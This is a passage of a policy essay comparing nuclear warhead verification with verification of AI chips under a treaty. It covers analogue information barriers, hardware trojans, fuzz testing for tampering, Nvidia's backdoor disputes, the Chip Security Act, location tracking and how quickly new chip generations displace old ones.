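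Kowitt and colleagues replaced the digitizer with a circuit of about 500 separate parts, mainly resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors of a common type, each roughly a centimetre in size. After every neutron pulse, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage measures the time since the pulse. Two comparators open a gate when the voltage passes one preset level and close it at another. While the gate is closed, an amplifier diverts the detector's signal to ground. The next stage discards pulses of the wrong size, many of which come from gamma rays, and a simple counter counts the rest. A row of lights shows the total in binary, and the operator times the measurement with a stopwatch.

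Detector signals from outside the agreed time window might reveal something about the warhead, but they reach only the 15 components of the gated amplifier. The host can therefore concentrate on those 15 when looking for leaks. The inspector cares about all 500 components in the circuit, because a fault in any of them could make the count wrong.

The team tested the circuit at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. A foil of highly enriched uranium, 0.7 millimetres thick and 91.7 per cent uranium-235, stood in for a real weapon component. The hoax was a 2-millimetre plate of depleted uranium, with a plastic disc added to match the hydrogen in the foil's case. Strips of uranium enriched to 19.8 per cent served as the mask.

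The circuit counted neutrons in two windows. One, from 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, covers an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. The other, from 95 to 105 microseconds, covers energies that neither isotope absorbs strongly. The second window guards against a host that replaces the uranium-235 with something that absorbs neutrons of every energy. Dividing the first count rate by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. An inspector would have seen only the following results:

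| Date | Target | Count in the absorption window | Count in the comparison window | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Highly enriched | 326 in 720 s | 1,022 in 840 s | 0.372 ± 0.024 |
| 2 September | Highly enriched | 707 in 1,571 s | 1,182 in 960 s | 0.366 ± 0.017 |
| 4 September | Highly enriched | 2,321 in 4,424 s | 3,713 in 2,645 s | 0.374 ± 0.010 |
| 4 September | Depleted (hoax) | 1,383 in 2,207 s | 2,918 in 2,243 s | 0.482 ± 0.016 |

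The three measurements of enriched uranium agree and have a combined ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008. The hoax differs from that by six standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in a billion trials. The team's cross-check with a digitizer gave similar ratios, 0.362 and 0.489.

The neutron generator was unstable on 3 September, and Kowitt and colleagues left that day's data out of the main result. The ratios were 0.388 and 0.390 for the enriched uranium and 0.453 for the hoax. By the same statistical test, the hoax differed from the enriched uranium by about three standard deviations, which is in the right direction but much weaker than the main result. To correct for the instability, the team used a digitizer to count the total number of pulses, although the circuit was designed to work without one. They expect an additional analogue counter to do this job in future.

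The hoax was also easy to detect because the two targets were near opposite extremes of enrichment. A target of intermediate enrichment would take longer to distinguish. Kowitt and colleagues did not test plutonium, realistic shapes, or a dummy with the right isotopes in the wrong arrangement.

The paper acknowledges that parts of the trust problem remain unsolved. Someone could alter or replace a component at the factory or during shipping. The paper leaves treaty negotiators to settle where parts may come from, and it does not specify how many the parties should destroy in testing or how often they should repeat the checks. It also does not deal with the rest of the measuring chain, which includes the detector, its high-voltage supply, the cables and the connection to the neutron generator. This is a considerable gap, because a host that could alter the pulses before they reached the board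 would get a false result even from a circuit that no one had tampered with.

To protect the host, Kowitt and colleagues borrow a procedure from Engel and Danagoulian. The inspector supplies n copies of the instrument, the host takes apart all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. That formula applies if the inspector doctors exactly two copies and needs the host to keep both. If the inspector doctors only one, the chance that the host keeps it is 2/n, or 20 per cent for ten copies. One doctored copy might be enough to leak information, and the host would need 100 copies to reduce that chance to 2 per cent.

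### From 500 parts to 336 billion

Nvidia says its current accelerator, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon in one package. How that compares with the transistor count of the warhead equipment depends on which generation of information barrier you choose.

| Equipment | Number of parts | Rubin transistors for each part |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue barrier of Kowitt and colleagues | About 500 components | 672 million |
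| MOS 6502 processor | 4,237 transistors | 79 million |
| Processor in Sandia's template system | About 4 million transistors | 84,000 |

At one second per part, an inspector would need about eight minutes to check the analogue board, 71 minutes for the 6502, and more than 10,000 years for Rubin.

The accelerators are also only part of the machine. Nvidia sells a rack with 72 of them, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) puts the whole rack at 220 trillion transistors. The 72 accelerators account for about 24 trillion, so nearly nine-tenths are elsewhere in the rack.

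These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because much of an accelerator consists of repeated blocks. Rubin has 224 copies of its main processing unit, and an inspector who understood one could compare the others with it. But a saboteur might need to change only one copy, or could change them all in the same way so that the inspector would find no difference between them.

X-rays work on the analogue board because its parts are large. Kowitt and colleagues consider features of around 50 nanometres much too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, and a current accelerator has even smaller ones. Even with a finer microscope, the inspector would have to image every layer of the chip and compare the result with a design she trusted. The layout of a current accelerator is a trade secret, unlike the circuit of the 6502, which anyone can look up.

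Electrical tests are limited instead by the number of states a chip can be in. Unlike a resistor, which responds the same way every time, a chip responds according to what it has stored. A circuit that stores 100 bits has 2^100 possible states, and a tester that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. An accelerator stores many billions of bits. Engineers therefore test a tiny sample of states, which works well for finding manufacturing faults but poorly for finding a hidden switch that responds to one particular number.

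Taking a chip apart gives the closest view but destroys the chip, so how much the laboratory learns about the chips still in the data centre depends on how the inspector chose the ones to destroy. The host can give up an unused accelerator far more readily than an information barrier that has measured a warhead, because accelerators come in large numbers of nominally identical copies and a new one contains none of the host's secrets. The laboratory then has to analyse 336 billion transistors. Even a complete map of them might miss a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change made during design or manufacture, because an attacker can manipulate hardware below the level of the transistor (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020, *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*).

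Even a perfect inspection of the silicon would not check the software. An accelerator runs firmware, built-in code that controls functions such as start-up and power, and receives its work through a driver, a program on the server that houses it. Either could make uncompromised hardware produce false reports. The inspector can use a hash to confirm that a file is the version both sides approved, but the hash does not show that this version is free of hidden functions or that the chip is running it. The problem is small for the Apple barrier, which needs 4,000 bytes of code, and absent for the analogue board, which needs none.

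### Testing how the equipment behaves

When there are too many parts to inspect, the inspector can look for signs of tampering in the equipment's behaviour. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried this on a gamma-ray detector. Fuzz testing began in the late 1980s as a way to find bugs by giving a program random inputs to see whether it crashed. In the 2024 version, the inspector runs the instrument with random settings, keeps them secret and records the output for each. After the host has taken the instrument away for certification and returned it, the inspector repeats the same settings and compares the two sets of outputs.

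The host has an opportunity to cheat while it holds the instrument. Under New START, inspectors who brought their own radiation detectors had to send them 30 days in advance. The host could partly disassemble the detectors during an eight-hour examination, with the inspectors present, and kept them in its own facility between uses.

Vavrek and colleagues assumed that the host could defeat most seals, locks and passwords. They simulated two attacks that altered a widely used software library but left the instrument's own program unchanged. An inspector who checked only a hash of that program would have found nothing wrong.

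In the first attack, the host has secretly removed a tenth of the radioactive material from a weapon. The inspection is due between 2 and 3 pm, and during that hour the altered code duplicates a random tenth of the gamma-ray counts to make up the difference. The second attack works at any time, adding or dropping counts to bring the total close to the value the host expects from a genuine weapon.

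The test consisted of 100 measurements of 30 seconds each on a caesium-137 source, with random values for the detector's amplification and pulse width. For the first attack, the inspector also set the instrument's clock to random times between 1 and 4 pm. A statistic measured the difference between each spectrum and its earlier counterpart, and was near 1 if the two differed only by chance.

With the alarm threshold at 2, the untouched system triggered no alarms. The first attack triggered 38 in 100 measurements, because about a third of the random clock times fell in the critical hour. The second attack triggered 70, but for that test Vavrek and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted, and even the untouched system produced what looks like a false alarm on its first measurement. The two series were taken in one place, only a few hours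 apart, whereas under a treaty the instrument might travel between countries and come back weeks later.

A more basic limit is that random testing finds only triggers that the inspector is likely to hit. The first attack was active for a third of the clock times under test, so the chance of missing it in 100 tries was (2/3)^100, which is effectively zero. If the trigger had responded to one setting in a million, 100 tries would have had a 0.01 per cent chance of finding it. Vavrek and colleagues describe a more realistic case, malicious code that acts only when the detector detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, so a test with caesium would never set it off. The inspector could use uranium and plutonium sources instead, but that would make the operation more difficult.

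They also expect fuzz testing to be of limited use for information barriers, which typically release between one and six bits. Warhead instruments also often have few settings to vary, because designers leave them out for security. Having so few output bits and settings makes a barrier easy to inspect but hard to fuzz.

Accelerators are better suited to the method. They can run an enormous variety of programs, and with carefully written software they can return the same answer each time, so the inspector would not need a statistical threshold. The inspector could also run different tests on many identical chips at once. But the larger range of inputs also makes a trigger easier to hide, and no realistic number of random tests would find one that responds only to a single 64-bit number.

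The method also detects only changes since the first series of tests. In Vavrek and colleagues' scenario, the inspector owns the instrument and knows it was sound at the start. An inspector of AI chips would have to take her baseline from a chip someone else designed and made, so the method would miss any flaw already in the design.

### Whether anyone can prove a device clean

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends that researchers give very low priority to building general-purpose processors or accelerators that two rival states can both trust. It quotes a review's statement that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

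Cankaya's link leads to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which appears to be the source of the quotation. The research paper proposes a way to compare warheads that protects the secret without electronics or software, so Kemp and colleagues had some interest in stressing the weaknesses of electronics.

Researchers with different approaches have since reached much the same view. Kütt and Glaser, who do want to use a computer, reported in 2019 that no widely accepted system had emerged. Vavrek and colleagues, who tried to detect tampering in ordinary modern equipment, still called authentication an open problem in 2024. Kowitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current inspection techniques cannot rule out undeclared logic among millions of transistors. The statement therefore seems to hold for anything as complex as a modern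 microprocessor.

It is unclear whether the parties can fully check a very simple device. Mathematical methods can prove that a small program or circuit design meets its specification, and Cankaya relies on them for the smallest parts of a monitoring system, but they do not prove that the chip in the rack matches the design. The analogue board has 500 large components, so the parties can compare it with its design part by part. This comes closer to a full check than is possible with any digital barrier so far, but no government has yet had to decide whether to accept the board in a treaty inspection.

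### When the accelerator is also the instrument

Comparing an accelerator with an information barrier is unfair when the inspector uses separate equipment, because the accelerator is then the object under inspection, like the warhead. In warhead verification, both sides are expected to trust only the detector. The separate equipment for chips could be a network tap, for example, which could be much simpler than the chips at either end of the cable.

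The objection does not work for mechanisms inside the accelerator. A chip that signs a record of its own activity is both the object being inspected and the measuring instrument, like a warhead with a built-in detector that reports whether the warhead is real. Commercial chips already have functions of this general kind. Nvidia, for example, advertises confidential computing across a whole Rubin rack. Confidential computing usually refers to features that protect data during processing and let a remote customer confirm, through attestation, that the hardware is genuine.

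A customer who uses confidential computing typically wants protection from the company that runs the data centre. Under a treaty, the host might be a government that holds the chips for years and can pressure domestic companies. Cankaya argues that attestation depends on trust in the supply chain, and that rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial vendor to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. Philippe and d'Errico warn that attackers may also extract cryptographic keys from hardware. A host that obtained a chip's key could sign false records, and the inspector could not distinguish them from genuine ones by their signatures.

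A designer could try to reduce the amount of hardware that needs trust, as Kowitt and colleagues did when they confined the sensitive signals to 15 parts. What remains is usually called the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system to be secure. An accelerator might have a small, separate security block that holds the key and signs the records, and the two sides might be able to examine a block that small.

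However, the security block would sign whatever figures the rest of the chip gave it. If the firmware undercounted the chip's operations, the block would put a valid signature on a false record. Kowitt and colleagues' board has a smaller version of the same problem, since it counts whatever pulses the detector sends. A security block is more useful for a claim it can support by itself, such as the chip's identity, than for a claim about what billions of other transistors have computed.

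If a treaty relies on an AI chip's own reports, the inspector has to trust the company that designed the chip, wrote its firmware and installed its key. Some designers, including Cankaya, therefore favour architectures in which neither state has to trust the chip.

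## Dealing with private manufacturers

Warhead inspections do not depend on a private company in this way. State laboratories design the warheads, and they or their foreign counterparts design the measuring equipment. Contractors run some of the American laboratories, but the government owns the designs and decides who sees them. Britain and Norway were therefore able to develop an information barrier together and publish its circuit diagrams.

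Accelerators are commercial products. Nvidia, the largest designer, is an American company that sells chips to customers in many countries but does not make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. A treaty between the United States and China would rely heavily on the work of Nvidia and TSMC, neither of which would be a party to it.

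### A supplier with its own secrets and customers

In a warhead inspection, the secrets are in the warhead, and the two sides can publish everything about the detector. When a chip reports on itself, the chip is also the measuring equipment, and its design is secret because the manufacturer wants to keep it from rivals. An inspector comparing an accelerator with a trusted design would need the manufacturer's files. A Chinese inspector would probably also need an American export licence, because the export rules cover technical information as well as goods. The host usually cannot help, because a data centre's owner knows little more about the inside of its chips than the inspector does.

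The company also has to obey its home government. Who has reason to worry about that depends on who owns the chips.

| Host | Home country of the chip designer | Party that has to trust the other side's supplier | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | China, as inspector | The chips under-report their work |
| China | United States | China, as host | The chips leak secrets or stop on command |
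| China | China | United States, as inspector | The chips under-report their work |

In warhead verification, the host normally supplies the equipment, so it at least knows where the equipment came from. The middle row is unusual because a Chinese company that runs Nvidia chips would be checked with equipment from the inspector's own country.

The chip designer also has to sell to the people whose chips the treaty would check. A feature that reports on a chip's owner gives that owner a reason to buy from someone else, and the lost sales could cost far more than the engineering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' lowest estimates for verification hardware that rival states could use were tens of millions of dollars and two years, though the most pessimistic experts it consulted thought such hardware impossible at any price. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in one recent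 quarter from its less advanced chips alone (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for the Chinese market and limited its performance to comply with American export rules. According to CPO Magazine, the Trump administration at first called the chip's sale a loophole, then allowed exports in July 2025 after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, soon summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden means of access. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions.

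The concern stemmed from the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced that May. The bill would have required exported accelerators to have location verification, but American lawmakers had not yet made such features mandatory when the regulators asked about them.

Nvidia published a flat denial in English and Chinese. It contained no technical evidence that an outsider could check, and it is hard to see what evidence would have been enough, since even much simpler electronics are difficult to inspect. Showing regulators the design files would have exposed Nvidia's most valuable secrets without establishing whether the chips matched the designs.

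The dispute is weak evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, because China also wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and a public warning about an American product serves that aim whether or not the officials believe it. By December 2026 the trade had shrunk for other reasons too. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling its more powerful H200 under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

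### What Nvidia objects to

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, makes the denial as part of a wider argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argues that any kill switch, a control that lets someone disable a chip remotely, creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would find and use. He also expects kill switches to destroy foreign customers' trust in American technology.

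His main example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls, but the government could obtain a stored copy of the key. A researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial telephone ever included it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* uses the same example against the newer bill.

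The Clipper chip is a fair precedent for a control to which one government holds the key. It is a weaker precedent for a treaty mechanism that both governments have examined and that can only release an agreed answer. Such a mechanism would not need the ability to stop the chip, and the parties could publish how it works. It would still add code and a key for attackers to target, so the security objection remains.

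The harder conflict is over who controls the feature. Reber accepts software for diagnostics and monitoring if it is optional and runs with the user's knowledge and consent. A treaty mechanism could run with the host's knowledge and consent, but it could not be optional. A host that could switch it off would do so before a forbidden training run, or claim it had broken down.

### From location tracking to a choice of mechanisms

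The Chip Security Act changed considerably on its way through Congress. The later text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding to the annual defence bill.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
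| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted the chip illegally |
| Checking what a chip computes | Officials must study "workload verification methods" | No specific mention |
| Altering chips that someone has acquired illegally | Officials must study it | No specific mention |
| Kill switches | No specific mention | The act does not direct officials to require them |
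| Location features that need new hardware | No specific mention | The act does not direct officials to require them |

Under the House text, an approved mechanism could be a periodic audit at the customer's site, a statement from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, or a location check using signals to a known server. The Commerce Department could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and customers. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the definition does not require audits to be unannounced, so a cheating owner might move chips before the auditors arrive.

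The bill no longer names workload verification, the part of the original closest to what an AI agreement needs. Officials could still examine it under a clause that lets them consider any other appropriate method. But the text that has advanced is about checking whether a chip is in the wrong country, which is easier than checking what it has computed.

The reassurance about kill switches is also weaker than it appears. The amendment states that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require them, which is not the same as a ban. Another clause leaves the department's existing export powers intact. Officials could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could demand that information from anyone involved in designing, making or selling the chip. That clause would lend some support to a Chinese regulator who suspected in 2025 that Washington could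 enlist Nvidia.

A House committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act and two related bills to the defence bill, which was the last approval the act's supporters needed. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December. Beijing had denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

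The companies' account of what is feasible has been hard to rely on. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in saying that his bill would work, so his account is not conclusive. Still, treaty negotiators would have a similar problem. A government can usually order its own weapons laboratory to answer truthfully, but the people who know best what a chip can do work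 for a company that may not want to add the feature.

### Location checks as a condition of sale

On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its accelerators) outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the software as a free, open-source tool that can show owners where their chips are, monitor the chips' condition and verify their integrity cryptographically. Nvidia also visits customers after delivery to check that the products are still where they should be.

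The software estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its communications. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay represents at most 100 kilometres of distance. An owner can make a chip seem further from the server by delaying its reply, but can make it seem closer only by extracting its secret key and answering from another machine. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That would require the servers to account for all but about a third of a millisecond of the delay.

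A location check with an error of 20 miles can show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than Shanghai, but it cannot distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, or a declared data centre from a secret one in the same city. An inspector could use the check to detect that a chip had left the region, but would need a visit to confirm which building it was in.

Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 accelerators, which is about 1 per cent of the number the company had shipped by the end of 2025. The new requirement should raise that figure, although Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia had not given a start date.

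Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned that developers could get around location checks by renting computing power in another country. American officials evidently shared this concern. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. To learn who uses its chips, Nvidia has reportedly begun to ask neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips to them.

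The requirement departs from Reber's position in August 2025, when Nvidia supported monitoring as an optional service. The software still does not disable chips, and neoclouds can refuse it by going without Nvidia's products. But political pressure turned monitoring from an option into a condition of sale in only 15 months. A foreign government deciding whether to depend on Nvidia's assurances would have to consider how they might change over a similar period.

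### What export disputes can tell a treaty negotiator

One country imposes an export control on another, and the country whose access is limited has no reason to help. The Chip Security Act would exempt chips inside the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. The U.S. government would learn where other countries keep their chips without telling them anything about chips in the United States. China could reject that arrangement and still accept one that covered both countries.

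A treaty would give China a say in the mechanism's design and a reason to want it to work, since the same mechanism would provide evidence about American chips. It might also include what the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls multilateral auditing, in which several countries check the hardware and software for backdoors. Nobody offered China anything comparable in the H20 dispute, so the dispute cannot show how Chinese officials would respond to such an offer.

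Chinese officials' doubts about Nvidia's H20 chip show that a supplier's promise is a poor substitute for an examination. A treaty would not change that, because Nvidia would still be subject to American law. If the officials could not inspect the H20 well enough to settle their doubts when deciding whether to buy it, they would have the same difficulty when relying on the chip's reports as evidence of compliance.

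According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. The smugglers were evading a foreign government's export rules, often through several intermediaries. A state hiding chips from a treaty inspector would have more resources and could use its own customs service, so commercial tracking that fails against smugglers is unlikely to succeed against a government.

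### Chinese-made accelerators

So far most of the suspicion has concerned American chips in Chinese hands, but that may not last. One of the bills attached to the defence package would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. If China can buy fewer American chips, it has to rely more on its own designers, such as Huawei. A treaty would then have to cover two supplies of chips, and American inspectors would depend on reports from Chinese equipment.

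The United States has kept Huawei's equipment out of American telecommunications networks for years on the grounds that the Chinese government could compel the company to spy. Chinese regulators expressed much the same suspicion about Nvidia. American officials would therefore be unlikely to trust Huawei to report on China's compliance with an arms agreement.

Equal dependence might make a deal easier to sell politically, because both governments would be taking the same risk, but it would not make either side's evidence more reliable. If each state can make its own chips under-report, a treaty that relies on those chips gives both of them an opportunity to cheat.

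A company that adds a monitoring feature to its chips may lose sales to a foreign rival that does not. The House amendment allows the Commerce Department to waive the act's requirements if foreign chips without such features become common enough to put an undue burden on American competitiveness. A treaty that required equivalent features in both Nvidia and Huawei chips would largely remove this disadvantage, so in this respect manufacturers would find it easier to accept than the American law.

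### The case for concentrated production

The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees the concentration of chip production as an advantage, because a verification system would need the cooperation of only a few companies. If TSMC reported how many accelerators it made, and someone checked the reports, inspectors could compare that total with the number of chips that states declared. No outside supplier ever had such a count of nuclear warheads, because the nuclear powers built them in their own secret plants. A handful of chip designers and one manufacturer could also add a new feature to most future accelerators.

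This makes counting easier, but TSMC's records end when the chips leave its hands, so the inspector still has to follow them through assembly, sale and resale. The records also do not cover chips made in Chinese factories. Another problem is that the main factories are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has reason to doubt that a Taiwanese company would be neutral in a dispute with the United States.

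Concentrated manufacturing helps less with adding verification features to chips. The board expects sophisticated on-chip features to take a few years to develop and to reach enough of the world's computing power. Meanwhile, the millions of accelerators already in use would keep running without them. A central factory is also an attractive target for sabotage, since one hidden change to a common design could reach chips in every country.

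Unlike warheads, chips are mass-produced, which offers some protection against a hidden flaw ordered by a government. If the same accelerator is on sale everywhere, an inspector can buy copies anonymously and examine them, as Tolk recommended for the parts of an information barrier. A government that ordered a flaw would also put it into its own data centres, where a rival might discover and exploit it. Both protections require that everyone gets the same chip. The H20 was a separate product for China, so neither applied to it in full. The House amendment would allow mechanisms to differ by region and customer, which would weaken both protections further. A treaty could require each designer to sell the same chip, with the same firmware, in both countries, but that would conflict with any export rule that reserves the best chips for allies.

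### Companies that already accept inspectors

Private ownership has not prevented verification in the nuclear industry. Baker notes that nuclear agreements restrict companies as well as governments, and that their negotiators had to protect commercial secrets, limit costs and disruption, and avoid putting national industries at a disadvantage. The IAEA applies safeguards through agreements with states, which then require companies under their jurisdiction to keep accounts and admit inspectors. A government could impose the same requirements on a chip designer or cloud provider that did not want to cooperate.

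Baker's rough calculations also suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. That estimate covers inspectors and interruptions to work, but not the cost of developing and building chip mechanisms, which Baker thinks further research and a narrow scope could keep affordable. The nuclear record is therefore a good answer to the objection that companies would refuse because of concerns about access, money or ordinary business secrets.

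The nuclear record is much less helpful in deciding whether to trust the product. An IAEA inspector at a private fuel plant measures the company's uranium with agency-approved equipment and does not rely on the uranium itself for an accurate record of how it is used. Domestic law could force a chip designer to open its files to foreign inspectors, at a high commercial cost, but it could not make the chips easier to inspect.

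## Keeping an approval valid as chips and methods change

Two governments could examine a chip thoroughly, approve it and have to start again the following year. An approval covers one design running one version of its software, and both change quickly.

Warheads change far more slowly. The American W76 entered service in 1978, and refurbished versions are still on Trident submarines. Verification equipment has developed about as slowly, and thirty years of work have not produced a widely accepted information barrier. The research remained relevant because many of the same warhead types were still in service. If a laboratory refurbishes a warhead and changes its radiation signature, inspectors need a new template, but they can make it with an instrument they already trust. If an accelerator is used to monitor its own activity, any change to the accelerator also changes the instrument.

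### A new generation about every year

Nvidia used to launch a new generation of AI chips about every two years, but since 2024 the gap has been closer to one year. Its competitors have similar schedules.

| Designer | Launches | Months between launches |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A100 (May 2020), H100 (March 2022), B200 (March 2024), B300 (March 2025), Rubin (January 2026) | 22, 24, 12, 10 |
| Google | TPU v4 (May 2021), v5e (August 2023), v5p (December 2023), Trillium (May 2024), Ironwood (April 2025) | 27, 4, 5, 11 |
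| AMD | MI300X (December 2023), MI325X (October 2024), MI350 series (June 2025) | 10, 8 |
| Huawei (plans from September 2025) | Ascend 950 (during 2026), 960 (late 2027), 970 (late 2028) | About 12 |

Some of these launches are upgrades of an existing design, such as the B300, which belongs to the same Blackwell family as the B200. Chips also take time to reach customers, so inspectors who got early samples would have some time to work. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, more than six months after the launch. But sales then move quickly to the new product. By January 2026, ten months after its launch, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the H100's share had fallen below a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

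Approving one generation of chips gives little assurance about the next. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, Blackwell has 208 billion and Rubin has 336 billion, so nobody outside the company has examined most of the circuitry in a new chip. Even when engineers reuse a block, design software usually rearranges it for the new chip, so an inspector cannot simply overlay the old images on the new ones. Each new design also gives a saboteur another opportunity. The inspector does keep her test programs and her general knowledge of how the chips work, which should make the second examination faster than the first.

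Software changes more often than hardware. Nvidia publishes security fixes for its drivers roughly every three months. If an approval took six months, the approved version would always be about two releases behind, and the host would have to run either software with publicly known flaws or software the inspector had not approved. If Nvidia shared its source code, the inspector could read only the altered lines, then compile the code herself to confirm that it produced the file Nvidia released. This would take much less work than a full review, although a single altered line could stop a counter.

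The parties could let the host install urgent fixes immediately and review them afterwards, but the host could then declare an emergency to gain a few weeks without supervision. Updates also make it harder to test for tampering. Vavrek and colleagues proposed comparing an instrument's behaviour with an earlier baseline, but a legitimate update may change the results. The inspector then needs a new baseline from a chip that she has less reason to trust.

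### How quickly new chips displace old ones

An approval loses coverage as the world adds computing power. Suppose installed computing power doubles every T months and nobody retires any chips. Then the total t months ago was 2^(−t/T) of today's, and because all those chips are still running, they supply that same share now. With a doubling time of 12 months, chips more than 36 months old supply 2^(−3), or 12.5 per cent, of today's computing power.

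Growth is faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales kept growing at that rate, the installed total would eventually grow at the same rate, and chips more than three years old would supply 2^(−4), or 6.25 per cent, of it. Epoch AI also estimates that the installed total tripled in 2025, a doubling time of 7.6 months. The total probably grew faster than sales because sales had risen about sixfold in 2023.

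| Doubling time | Share more than 1 year old | More than 2 years old | More than 3 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 9 months | 40% | 16% | 6.25% |
| 7.6 months (tripling every year) | 33% | 11% | 3.7% |

If the world's computing power doubles every nine months, approvals for every chip now in service would cover only 40 per cent of it after a year. A verification mechanism built into every new chip from today would cover the other 60 per cent by then, and about 94 per cent of the total after three years. Chips have an advantage over warheads here, because data-centre owners are buying new accelerators anyway, whereas a feature built into new warheads might take decades to reach most of an arsenal.

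The calculation depends on continued growth. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. If the total doubled every 24 months, chips more than three years old would still supply 35 per cent of it. A treaty that restricted AI development might itself reduce demand for chips and so delay the spread of the mechanism the treaty relied on.

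The assumption that nobody retires chips is reasonable over a few years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years. Scrapping old chips would make the new mechanism's share rise faster. Selling them second-hand might only move them somewhere the inspector could not see.

A mechanism also cannot spread until someone has developed it, which would take two years by the lowest estimate that the UN Scientific Advisory Board received. If computing power doubles every nine months, the mechanism would take another 30 months to reach 90 per cent of it. By then designers would have released at least two more generations of chips, and the parties would have had to approve the mechanism again in each.

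A small remaining share can still be a lot of computing power. Chips in service today will be just as capable in 2029. The Decoder puts the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. At a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second each, roughly 11,700 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in 100 days. Real training runs more slowly, so a developer would need perhaps two or three times as many, which is still well under 1 per cent of the stock. Even if 94 per cent of the world's computing power had the mechanism, a developer could therefore still carry out a forbidden run on older chips, and the inspector would have to know where those chips were.

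### The same chips do more each year

Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations. A treaty limit set as a number of operations therefore allows more capable models every year, even if the chips stay the same.

The effect is easiest to see in the cost of running models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips and competition between companies, so it is not a direct measure of better methods.

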